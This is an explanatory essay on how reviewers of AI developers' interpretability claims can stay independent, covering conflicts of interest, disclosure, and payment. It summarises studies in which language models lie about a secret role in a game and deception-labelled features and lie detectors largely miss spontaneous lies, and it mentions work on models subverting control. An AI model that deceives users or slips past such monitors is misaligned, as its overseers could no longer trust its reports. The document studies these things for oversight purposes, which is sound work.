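# Keeping Reviewers of AI Developers' Interpretability Work Independent: Funding, Hiring, Access and Capture

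## What an interpretability reviewer judges, and why independence matters

An interpretability review is an outside check of an AI developer's claims about how its model works inside. The reviewer is a person or organisation that gets privileged access to the model, its data or the staff who studied it, and reports whether the claims hold up. Some of these claims bear directly on safety. For example, a company that can recognise deception inside a model can argue that it would catch a model that deceives its users. Other outsiders cannot inspect the model themselves, so they depend on the reviewer, who may receive a fee from the developer, hope for a job there, or need its permission to do another review next year.

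Such ties matter more when the reviewer has more room to favor one conclusion over another, and interpretability methods leave a lot of room.

### How mechanistic interpretability works

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next word. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. Anyone with access can record them, but a list of thousands of numbers for each word means nothing to a reader. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the numbers represent and how the model uses them to produce its output.

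Interpreting single neurons, each of which is one number in the list, mostly fails because one neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other shapes in the space of activations that correspond to a concept such as past tense or refusal. Under the survey's definition, a feature's activity must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. These requirements need different evidence, and a developer can easily show that a feature predicts a concept without showing that it is causally relevant.

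Researchers often use a sparse dictionary to find features. They train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of dictionary entries. The dictionary has far more entries than the activation has numbers, but only a few may be active on any input, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes. Each entry may then stand for something a person can recognise. A language model often reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "deception and betrayal". Features or larger model parts that act together to produce a behaviour form a circuit, which researchers draw as a graph of the parts and the information flowing between them.

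Up to this point the evidence for a feature is a correlation. To test cause, researchers intervene. They set the feature to zero (ablation), push it up or down (steering), or swap in the value it took on some other input (activation patching), and then measure the change in the output. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

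Here $f(x)$ is the model's ordinary run, the second term is a run in which reference values $\tilde h$ replace the activations of $S$, and $M$ is a score for the output, such as whether the answer was false. Somebody has to choose the inputs, the reference values and the score.

### One claim and the judgments behind it

Suppose a developer writes: "This feature detects deception, and we monitor it." The claim is invented, but the difficulties in checking it are real.

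The reviewer must first decide which features to examine. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands, and the developer will naturally present the one that worked. Barez and colleagues list this kind of cherry-picking among the field's standing problems, along with missing failure cases and missing coverage statistics. The dictionary's contents also depend partly on chance. If researchers retrain it from a different random starting point (a "seed"), often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Frequent, clear-cut features tend to survive, while rare or context-specific ones vary a good deal, and a deception feature could well be one of the rare ones. A reviewer can accept the dictionary the developer offers or insist on five retrained ones, which takes computing time and uses up goodwill.

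Feature labels can also be unreliable. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), by four independent researchers, tested features labelled as related to deception. The researchers gave models a mock transcript of a party game in which the model holds a secret role, the other players demand that it reveal its side, and a false answer helps it win. All 38 models gave the false answer at least once. In a public dictionary for Google's Gemma models, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of these cases, and only one about secrecy activated reliably. The team then turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but the model still misstated its role. The same procedure on a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

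The paper describes these results as preliminary, which is fair given that each model had only between 2 and 30 trials. It also leaves open whether the labels are wrong or the behaviour arises from a computation spread too widely for any one feature to capture. Still, the results show that a reviewer should not take a label as evidence of what a feature does.

The verdict also depends on the test cases. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports on detectors that read a model's activations. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation from truthful answers and 0.5 is chance, the detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on deception that the researchers had instructed the model to produce, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous deception. Spontaneous deception is presumably what the detectors are meant to catch, but it made up only 271 of 2,979 deceptive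 responses for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger one, so a single pooled score would hide the failure almost completely. A developer could publish that score without saying anything false, and only a reviewer who thought to split the test set would discover the failure.

A reviewer also decides whether to ask the developer to show that the feature beats a simple detector trained on raw activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared sparse features with raw activations at one layer of one Gemma model and found no clear improvement in detecting deception, apart from some gains in one setting.

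The reviewer must then decide how much unexplained activity to tolerate. One measure is the squared gap between the real activations and the dictionary's reconstruction of them, divided by the activations' variance, and it is never zero. Circuits, according to Barez and colleagues, typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour they are meant to explain. When researchers replaced a whole class of components in one 18-layer model with interpretable substitutes, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Whether explaining 70 per cent is good enough depends on what is in the other 30, because for a monitor aimed at rare and serious behaviour, the dangerous cases may be exactly the ones the explanation misses.

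Interventions look more objective, since they produce scores. Barez and colleagues set out three:

- Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers remove the feature.
- Sufficiency is the share that remains when they leave only the feature working.
- Specificity is the feature's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours.

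In a hypothetical test of necessity, a model gives false answers on 80 of 100 prompts, and on 60 after researchers zero the feature. The necessity score is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. No accepted threshold settles whether that confirms the claim. The developer can reasonably argue that models often have redundant pathways and that a low score is normal, and the reviewer has to decide whether that is an explanation or an excuse. Barez and colleagues concede that the cut-offs in their framework may lack theoretical grounding. Specificity is even easier to influence, because whoever picks the control behaviours can change the score. If the controls leave out fiction writing, a feature that responds to any invented story can pass as a deception detector.

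Finally, the reviewer judges the wording. "In one dictionary, this feature is more active on instructed lies than on true answers" and "this feature detects deception" could rest on the same experiments. For the second half of the claim, "we monitor it", the reviewer needs to ask whether the monitor covers all traffic or a sample, where the alarm threshold sits, and whether anybody reads the alarms. Reviewers and developers do go back and forth over text. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published two versions of its review of one section of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on how they differed. The second version anticipated changes to the report. Outside readers need such an appendix to tell whether a change is an honest correction or only softens the wording.

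A reviewer who gives the developer the benefit of the doubt on seeds, test cases, the unexplained remainder and the choice of verb will endorse a claim that a stricter colleague would reject. The reviewer doesn't have to lie to do this, and each choice will look defensible.

### Why readers have to rely on the reviewer

DeLeeuw and colleagues could test their features without any developer's permission because the models and dictionaries were public. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model. A reader of the invented claim has no activations, dictionary or list of the features that failed.

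Publishing more would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Readers can see the conclusions METR drew from those interviews but can't check the interviews themselves.

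A reader who cannot check a review has to judge the reviewer, partly on skill. But a skilled reviewer with a reason to be lenient is still a problem, and perhaps a worse one than an incompetent reviewer, because the report will be more convincing.

### Conflict of interest, independence and capture

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives a reviewer a reason to prefer one finding to another, whether or not it changes the finding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Those talks were a conflict of interest, but the assessment was still unflattering. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build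 more powerful AI on its own. This is some evidence that the job talks did not bias the overall result, though it cannot show whether a particular paragraph would have been harsher without them.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants maintains a code of ethics that separates independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that the reviewer's ties do not affect its judgment. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider who knew of the ties would still trust that judgment. A reviewer can have either one without the other, since one that owns shares in the developer might still be fair, and one with no visible ties might be swayed by a wish to be liked. Because nobody can inspect a reviewer's state of mind, rules on independence mostly address the ties that an outsider can see.

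Capture, a lasting tilt of a reviewer or regulator towards the interests or outlook of those it checks, is slower and harder to blame on anyone. It can happen without a bribe, a job offer or shares. A reviewer who spends a year among researchers who regard 70 per cent as an excellent result may come to agree, and no disclosure form would reveal the change. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the practice of seating evaluators among a developer's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This is an experienced observer's prediction, and the arrangements are too new to have produced evidence for or against it.

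The accountants' code also names five threats to sound judgment, and they carry over to interpretability with little adjustment:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the judgment. A reviewer whose contract comes up for renewal in the spring agrees to call 65 per cent of a behaviour "most of the mechanism".
- Self-review: the reviewer has to assess its own earlier work. It trained the dictionary that contains the deception feature, or advised on the monitor. To report that the feature vanishes under a new seed, it would have to report a fault in its own product.
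- Advocacy: the reviewer has promoted the developer's position so far that it can no longer judge that position fairly. Suppose it told a legislative committee that monitoring of internal features made the model safe to release, and six months later has to grade the monitor.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the reviewer too sympathetic, or too ready to accept the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes to Krywko how auditors get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and find that the staff have almost become friends. Such a reviewer may take a friend's word that the features left out of the analysis were only noise.
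- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the reviewer from acting objectively. A manager might remark that a report with the word "unsupported" in it would make further access difficult. The manager may also say nothing, and the reviewer may assume it.

One relationship with a developer can create several of these threats at once. A reviewer who stays at the developer for years, sells it software and hopes to return faces at least three, and a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, requiring the reviewer to disclose its fee does nothing about friendships formed over those years.

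### Who reviews whom in late 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists three outside evaluators: METR; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and Accenture, a consulting firm. METR's team has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is paying Accenture to attack models to find weaknesses, assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and test safeguards. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert control during training, testing and internal use. METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a further assessment of monitoring is planned. Transluce, a nonprofit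 research lab, has a six-week pilot on the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

Most of this work concerns risk reports, alignment tests and monitoring. Goodfire's assignment comes closest to interpretability review but is still quite different. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the main objective is to monitor and debug training runs and the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz says it looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". None of these assignments has as its central task accepting or rejecting a published claim such as "this feature detects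 deception". The evidence on how to keep a reviewer with that task independent therefore comes mostly from related reviews of AI companies and from older fields such as financial auditing, where researchers have decades of fees, job moves and failures to study.

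## List every tie between reviewer and developer

Before a review begins, someone should draw up a written register of the developer's ties to the reviewing organisation and to each person on its team. Each entry records the person, the tie, its dates, the person's planned part in the review and what the organisation decided to do about the tie. The mildest decision is disclosure, where the person does the work and the published report mentions the tie. Under recusal, the person stays off the review, and under refusal, the organisation turns the review down.

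A disclosure form that covers only money will miss many ties. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines a conflict as any situation in which "financial or other personal considerations" could compromise a researcher's judgment. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wrote a policy under which staff who investigate grants list family, romantic partners, close friends, financial supporters, past employers and mentors wherever these overlap with their grants, and update the list every year. Interpretability reviewers could use nearly the same list. It should also include co-authors, because the field is small and the person checking a feature may well have written papers with the people who found it.

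A workable register could use these questions:

| Tie | What to ask | How far back | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the developer own the reviewer, appoint its board or control its budget? | Now | Refuse |
| Payments and gifts | What has the developer paid or given, including free use of its models? Does any of it depend on the findings? | 48 months | Disclose; refuse if pay depends on the findings |
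| Equity | Does the organisation, a team member or anyone in a team member's household hold shares, options or a promise of either? | Now | Recuse the person; refuse if the organisation is the holder |
| Past jobs and consulting | Has anyone on the team worked for the developer? | 48 months; no limit for work on the model or methods under review | Disclose; recuse anyone who worked on what the review covers |
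| Future jobs | Has anyone applied for a job there, discussed one or received an offer? | From first contact until publication | Recuse |
| Family | Does a partner, parent, child or sibling work for the developer or own part of it? | Now | Disclose; recuse if the relative worked on the claims or manages people who did |
| Social ties | Does anyone have a close friend, former partner, housemate, mentor or co-author there? | 48 months | Disclose; recuse if that person worked on the claims |
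| Offices | Does the team share a building with the developer's staff? | 12 months | Disclose, and work elsewhere during the review |
| Donors | Do the reviewer's main donors hold stakes in the developer? | Now | Disclose |
| Competitors | Would any answer above be yes for a rival developer? | As above | Disclose; refuse if the rival controls the reviewer |

Look-back periods are conventions, and they vary widely. The journal PNAS counts interests from the 48 months before submission. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many medical journals use, goes back 36 months. Berkeley Madonna (2023), the policy of a software company that follows US Public Health Service rules on research funding, adds pay from the past 12 months to the value of any equity and sets a threshold of $5,000. The table uses the longest period for past jobs because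 looking further back mostly produces extra disclosures and excludes few people. It sets no minimum for equity because shares in a private AI company can multiply in value between disclosure and the report's publication.

How to handle past jobs, family and social ties depends on how close the tie is to the work under review. A reviewer who ran the developer's billing system three years ago can probably judge a deception feature fairly, and readers who know about the job can decide for themselves, but a reviewer who helped train the dictionary containing that feature can't judge it fairly.

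Because the field has few experts, recusal can leave a review team without anyone who has worked inside a developer. Such a team may not notice that the developer's ablation test used odd reference values. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology use for the panels that write their guidelines. A panelist with a relevant tie can take part in the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. In an interpretability review, a former employee could explain how the developer's tools work while colleagues choose the test cases and write the verdict.

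Some entries will be embarrassing or private, so the organisation can keep the full register internal and publish a version that says, for example, "one team member lives with a researcher at the developer who did not work on these claims". Readers need to know the kind of tie and which findings the person worked on, but can usually do without the name. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reports on AI evaluations, lists incentive structures alongside access, computing power, time and money. The public version would fit well there, because readers need all of these together to decide how far to trust a finding.

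### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the closest thing reviewers of AI companies have to a common form. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and includes a checklist near the end. It calls the developer the "system provider" and the reviewer the "evaluator".

Section 2.2 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." A reviewer that the developer owns or runs therefore fails the standard, no matter what it discloses.

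Section 2.4 sets this condition: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." Under this condition, item 3 calls for disclosure of equity stakes, including any stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in the reviewer. The question in item 5, which the checklist repeats, is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors.

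The AI Evaluator Forum went further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its conditions, an embedded evaluator (a reviewer who works inside the developer's offices or systems for weeks or months) should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or receive pay or rewards that depend on its findings. It should also disclose its conflicts of interest and mitigate them. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of such conditions and names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early users.

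Reviewers also have their own rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation to be recused. Apollo also turns down pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome. Outside its evaluation contracts, it accepts no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates.

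METR's conflict policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), uses a broader test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether, if METR published all of this, a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This procedure tests independence in appearance and can catch ties missing from a checklist.

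A weakness of this test is that METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's view. People who have worked among AI researchers for years may think a friendship with someone at the developer is ordinary and misjudge how it looks to a civil servant or a journalist. A reviewer could easily fix this by showing the written details to two or three people outside the field.

METR publicly commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and to disclosing in its reports any that it has not mitigated. This rule doesn't require it to disclose the mitigated ones, which readers may also want to know about. For example, if a reviewer disclosed that it took someone off the team because her brother works at the developer, readers could better judge how seriously the reviewer takes its own policy and how close the two organisations are.

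### How METR filled in its disclosures at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic illustrates how the form works in practice. The same questions about ties apply, although it was not an interpretability review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

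METR reported that it took no payment from Anthropic. It did receive free tokens, which let it use Anthropic's models without paying as other customers do, and it used most of them for data analysis. A medical author would also have to declare the equivalent, because the ICMJE form has a line for gifts, materials and services of this kind.

METR answered "No" to the question about whether any of its staff simultaneously worked for the developer. Its disclosures also mentioned that an evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. Both statements were accurate, but the "No" alone would have misled readers. They know about the talks because METR disclosed more than the question required.

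A developer's right to redact a review is a tie because it gives the developer power over the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It then reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This disclosure is a good model because it tells readers who held the power to redact and how much they used it.

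Readers of the completed form should also know that METR says it contributed to AEF-1, so it helped write the standard it reports against. This is normal in a young field where few people have done the work, but it gives outsiders a reason to read the standard closely, as Bak-Coleman has.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms, tested against the text

Bak-Coleman's November 2026 post was about the Forum's members and not yet about AEF-1. He mapped how investors in AI companies fund charities, how the charities fund reviewers, and how staff move between all three. He made the map with extensive help from AI and invites corrections, so anyone relying on a particular link should check it first. Some of the ties connect reviewers to each other. For example, Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. The register should have a line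 for ties between reviewers, because they matter if a developer hires two reviewers so that one can check the other.

People involved in the Forum's work then contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed him to AEF-1. That is the only reply he reports, and it led to his much harsher December post. He notes that nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, that about a third of them are self-citations, and that the standard doesn't address the large research literature on conflicts of interest.

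Bak-Coleman opens with an invented case in which Andy and his sister Ann found an AI company with money from their father. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up a reviewing organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is reviewing the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

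He appears to be right about the specific questions. The general sentence in section 2.4 would still oblige Andy to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and it is hard to see how he could honestly leave these out. But a general duty is easier to evade than a direct question. If the form has a line about job offers and Andy falsely writes "No", someone can later prove he lied. Without that line, he can leave the offer out and say he didn't think it was relevant.

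Bak-Coleman's first criticism of AEF-1 is that its employment question has no look-back period. He is right, because the question uses the word "simultaneously". Someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer from the developer can truthfully answer "No". He gives real examples. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, is listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card (OpenAI's safety document for that model), and later co-wrote the Transluce mental-health report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but that report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Neither example is evidence of a slanted finding, but a medical journal would expect an author to declare either tie if it fell within the journal's look-back period. AEF-1 could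 close the gap by stating how many months back its question applies.

The second is that AEF-1 doesn't bar control by a competitor. This is also correct, since section 2.2 mentions only the system provider. OpenAI could control a reviewer of Anthropic without breaching the standard, although section 2.4 would require disclosure of any equity stake. Such a reviewer might be too harsh on a rival, or too lenient if its owner hopes that a loose standard for claims about deception features will soon apply to the owner's claims too. This matters in practice because Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now an assessor at OpenAI. The Forum's own letter is stricter than its standard and rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general. Copying that phrase into section 2.2 would bar outright control, but a minority investment would still require only disclosure.

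The ICMJE form avoids this problem with a broader definition. Authors declare relationships with any third party whose interests the article may affect, which plainly includes a rival.

Third, Bak-Coleman finds the standard weak on relatives, friends and colleagues. He starts with its rule on direct equity, which covers holdings of a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependent but not those of Andy's sister or father. Medical journals support his criticism less on this point. The ICMJE's guidance mentions personal relationships and rivalries as possible conflicts, but its form has only a general line for other interests, not a separate one for a sibling or friend. Grant-makers such as Open Philanthropy, which lists partners, friends and mentors, offer a better model.

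His last complaint about the register is that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A nonprofit has no shares, so an item about equity in the reviewer won't cover its donors. The general sentence might, if the reviewer knows about a donor's investments and thinks they are relevant. The same problem has come up elsewhere. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between a United Nations AI panel and donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

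Donor entries also need dates, because policies change. In an earlier forum post, METR's founder Beth Barnes (posting as elizabethbarnes) described METR as open to some donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers and not for half or more of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by such employees or at their direction.

These criticisms are mostly about independence in appearance, and Bak-Coleman makes clear that he is not judging anyone's intentions. METR's record with Anthropic on independence in fact is fairly good, since it has twice made statements that a captured reviewer would probably have avoided. In May 2026, METR found that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind it had problems with sample size and framing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks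 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Friends and shared offices

Social ties are the hardest part of the register to fill in because they have no contract or start date. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no, and its first argument is about friendship. The main evidence is METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

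Gyges credits METR with candour but thinks the statement understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as conflicted, and so would one whose managers had a similar history with the client's managers. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard. The essay also says that Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy once funded the organisation from which METR spun out, though Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie.

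The comparison with accountants is reasonably good. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought its first cases over close personal relationships between auditors and their clients' staff. One Ernst & Young partner was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. Another had become close friends with a client's finance chief and ran up more than $100,000 in travel and entertainment expenses while socialising with him and his family. The firm paid $9.3 million to settle. In the first case, Ernst & Young had asked its auditors about family, employment and financial ties to the client, but not specifically about close relationships outside the family, and AEF-1 has a similar gap.

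METR's statement, however, is too general for readers to judge how much to worry or whether METR should have recused itself. "Some METR staff" could mean two people who never work on Anthropic or most of the team that does. A friendship with someone in Anthropic's sales department is very different from a friendship with the researcher whose claim is under review. The entry should state how many people on this team have a close tie, to which part of the company, and what each of them worked on.

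A shared office is easier to deal with, because the team can move out for the length of the review, or at least stop discussing it there. Embedded work undoes some of that separation by putting the reviewer in the developer's building, but those contacts have a known beginning and end.

Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. An accounting firm would know little about AI, but it could still check a list of jobs, shares and relationships against what people had declared. Unlike most AI researchers, it would also come from outside the social circle in question.

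### What disclosure can't do

Most ties in a good register will be disclosed so that readers can allow for them, but experiments give reasons to doubt that readers can do this.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate answers. Before answering, each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. In one condition, the adviser also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, the adviser earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator learned this in only one of them.

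Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24, so disclosure made the advice worse. Estimators discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, by about $6 compared with about $3 when it was hidden, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates averaged about $14 without a conflict, $17 with a hidden one and $18 with a disclosed one, so disclosure made the estimates less accurate too.

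In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers examined the reasons. Some advisers exaggerated more because they expected the listener to discount what they said. Others seemed to feel free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. The study also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

These exercises were short and involved small sums, and a reviewer with a public reputation has much more to lose than the students did. The part about readers probably carries over better, because a student could at least picture the size of a jar. Someone who learns that a reviewer was in job talks can't tell whether to read "the feature explains most of the behaviour" as 70 per cent or 40. A second opinion from a reviewer without the tie would help far more than a longer disclosure form.

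Even experts may not adjust their judgments for disclosed ties. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with more than 800 peer reviewers and almost 1,500 manuscripts. Half the reviewers received the authors' full ICMJE disclosures, but both groups gave the papers practically the same quality ratings. The disclosed ties may not have harmed the papers or, more worryingly, the reviewers may have had no way to turn a list of consulting fees into a lower score.

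Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Someone reading a published review alone has little reason to feel this pressure, but an official who meets the reviewer in person might. The official could ask to receive the list of ties in writing before the meeting, from someone other than the reviewer.

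Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could choose whether to take on a conflict of interest were more likely to turn it down if they knew they would have to disclose it. An organization that reviews interpretability work can use this effect by telling its staff, before it assembles the team, exactly which ties the report will publish. Someone thinking of applying for a job at the developer can then delay the application or stay off the review.

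## Decide who pays the reviewer

Readers struggle to correct for a conflict of interest even when they know about it, so removing the conflict is better than disclosing it. Payment is one of the easier ties to remove, unlike a friendship or a past job, because the people setting up the review can often choose whether the money comes from the developer, donors, an industry fund, a government or an insurer.

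The fees a reviewer hopes to earn in later years are a bigger threat to its independence than this year's fee, because a reviewer with a signed contract usually gets this year's fee whatever it reports.

### How expected fees weaken independence

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, notes that an auditor's costs are higher in its first year with a client than in later years, because it has to learn how the company works. Switching auditors also costs the client money, since its staff must explain the company again. The current auditor can therefore charge more than its yearly costs without losing the client to a cheaper rival. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor loses all the future surplus it expected if the client leaves, so the client can pressure it by threatening to leave.

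These start-up costs are probably higher for interpretability reviews. A reviewer's staff have to pass the developer's security checks and learn its internal tools before they can test a feature, and the developer's researchers have to spend time teaching them.

If a reviewer expects a surplus of *m* a year for *n* years, and discounts future money at a rate *r*, the relationship is worth

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{m}{(1+r)^t} = m \cdot \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

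In a hypothetical example, a reviewer expects a margin of $0.4 million a year for five years and uses a discount rate of 10 per cent. The relationship is then worth $0.4 million × 3.79, or about $1.52 million.

Suppose the reviewer then finds that the developer's deception feature misses most spontaneous lies. Reporting this would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, say from 10 to 50 per cent. An honest report would therefore cost the reviewer an expected 40 per cent of $1.52 million, or about $0.61 million.

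Suppressing the finding can also cost the reviewer money if anyone finds out. Suppose the chance of exposure is 5 per cent. A reviewer that cared only about money would report the finding only if the expected cost of exposure was more than $0.61 million. Exposure would therefore have to cost it more than about $12 million in lost clients, donations and legal bills, or thirty times its yearly margin from this developer.

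Changing the arrangement changes that threshold a great deal:

| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Exposure must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | $0.61m | $12.1m |
| The contract can run for only one more year | $0.15m | $2.9m |
| Someone repeats part of the work, which raises the chance of exposure to 20 per cent | $0.61m | $3.0m |
| An outside body controls renewal, so a bad finding raises the chance of losing the client by only 5 points | $0.08m | $1.5m |
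| The reviewer also earns a $2m margin each year on other work for the developer | $3.64m | $72.8m |

The final row is the reason to count everything the developer buys from the reviewer, not only the review. A developer can pay a modest fee for the review and much more for the reviewer's other work.

DeAngelo mainly argued that "low balling", where an auditor offers a first audit below cost to win the client, does not itself make the auditor less independent. Regulators at the time disliked the practice because they thought the auditor would go easy on the client to recover the loss. Bidders who expect a surplus from later reviews will give it up in advance by underbidding each other, so in the example a bidder might do the first review for up to $1.52 million below cost. Once the reviewer has taken that loss, it can't get the money back by being lenient or strict. Only the surplus still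 to come can influence it, and that surplus would exist even if a rule banned cheap first reviews. A free pilot is therefore no proof of independence if both sides expect a paid contract to follow.

The 40 points is the weakest number in the example because it rests on the assumption that developers punish bad news, and some may not. A developer that wants to find faults in its monitor before an attacker does has a reason to keep a strict reviewer. METR found fault with part of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access. But that is only one relationship, and it was so public that dropping METR would have looked terrible. A small, little-known reviewer doesn't have the same protection.

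### Would reputation be enough?

Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. DeAngelo herself made this argument in another 1981 paper, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*. An auditor with many clients risks the surplus it earns from all of them when it covers up for one, so a large auditor should be harder to corrupt than a small one.

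Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) builds a general theory on the same idea. Quasi-rents from one client tempt an auditor to go easy on that client, but the auditor forfeits the quasi-rents from all its other clients if it gets caught. Arruñada therefore sees spreading fee income across clients as the key safeguard, and he wants regulation to help such market forces work.

In the invented example, the chance of losing the client rises by 40 points and the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, so the deposit has to be at least eight times the value of that client. The reviewer would need more than eight other clients of equal value, all of whom would leave if they learned about the cover-up, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. It's also unclear that the other clients would leave. Companies drop a disgraced financial auditor because their investors no longer believe its reports,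 but a developer whose investors and customers don't read interpretability reviews might welcome a lenient reviewer.

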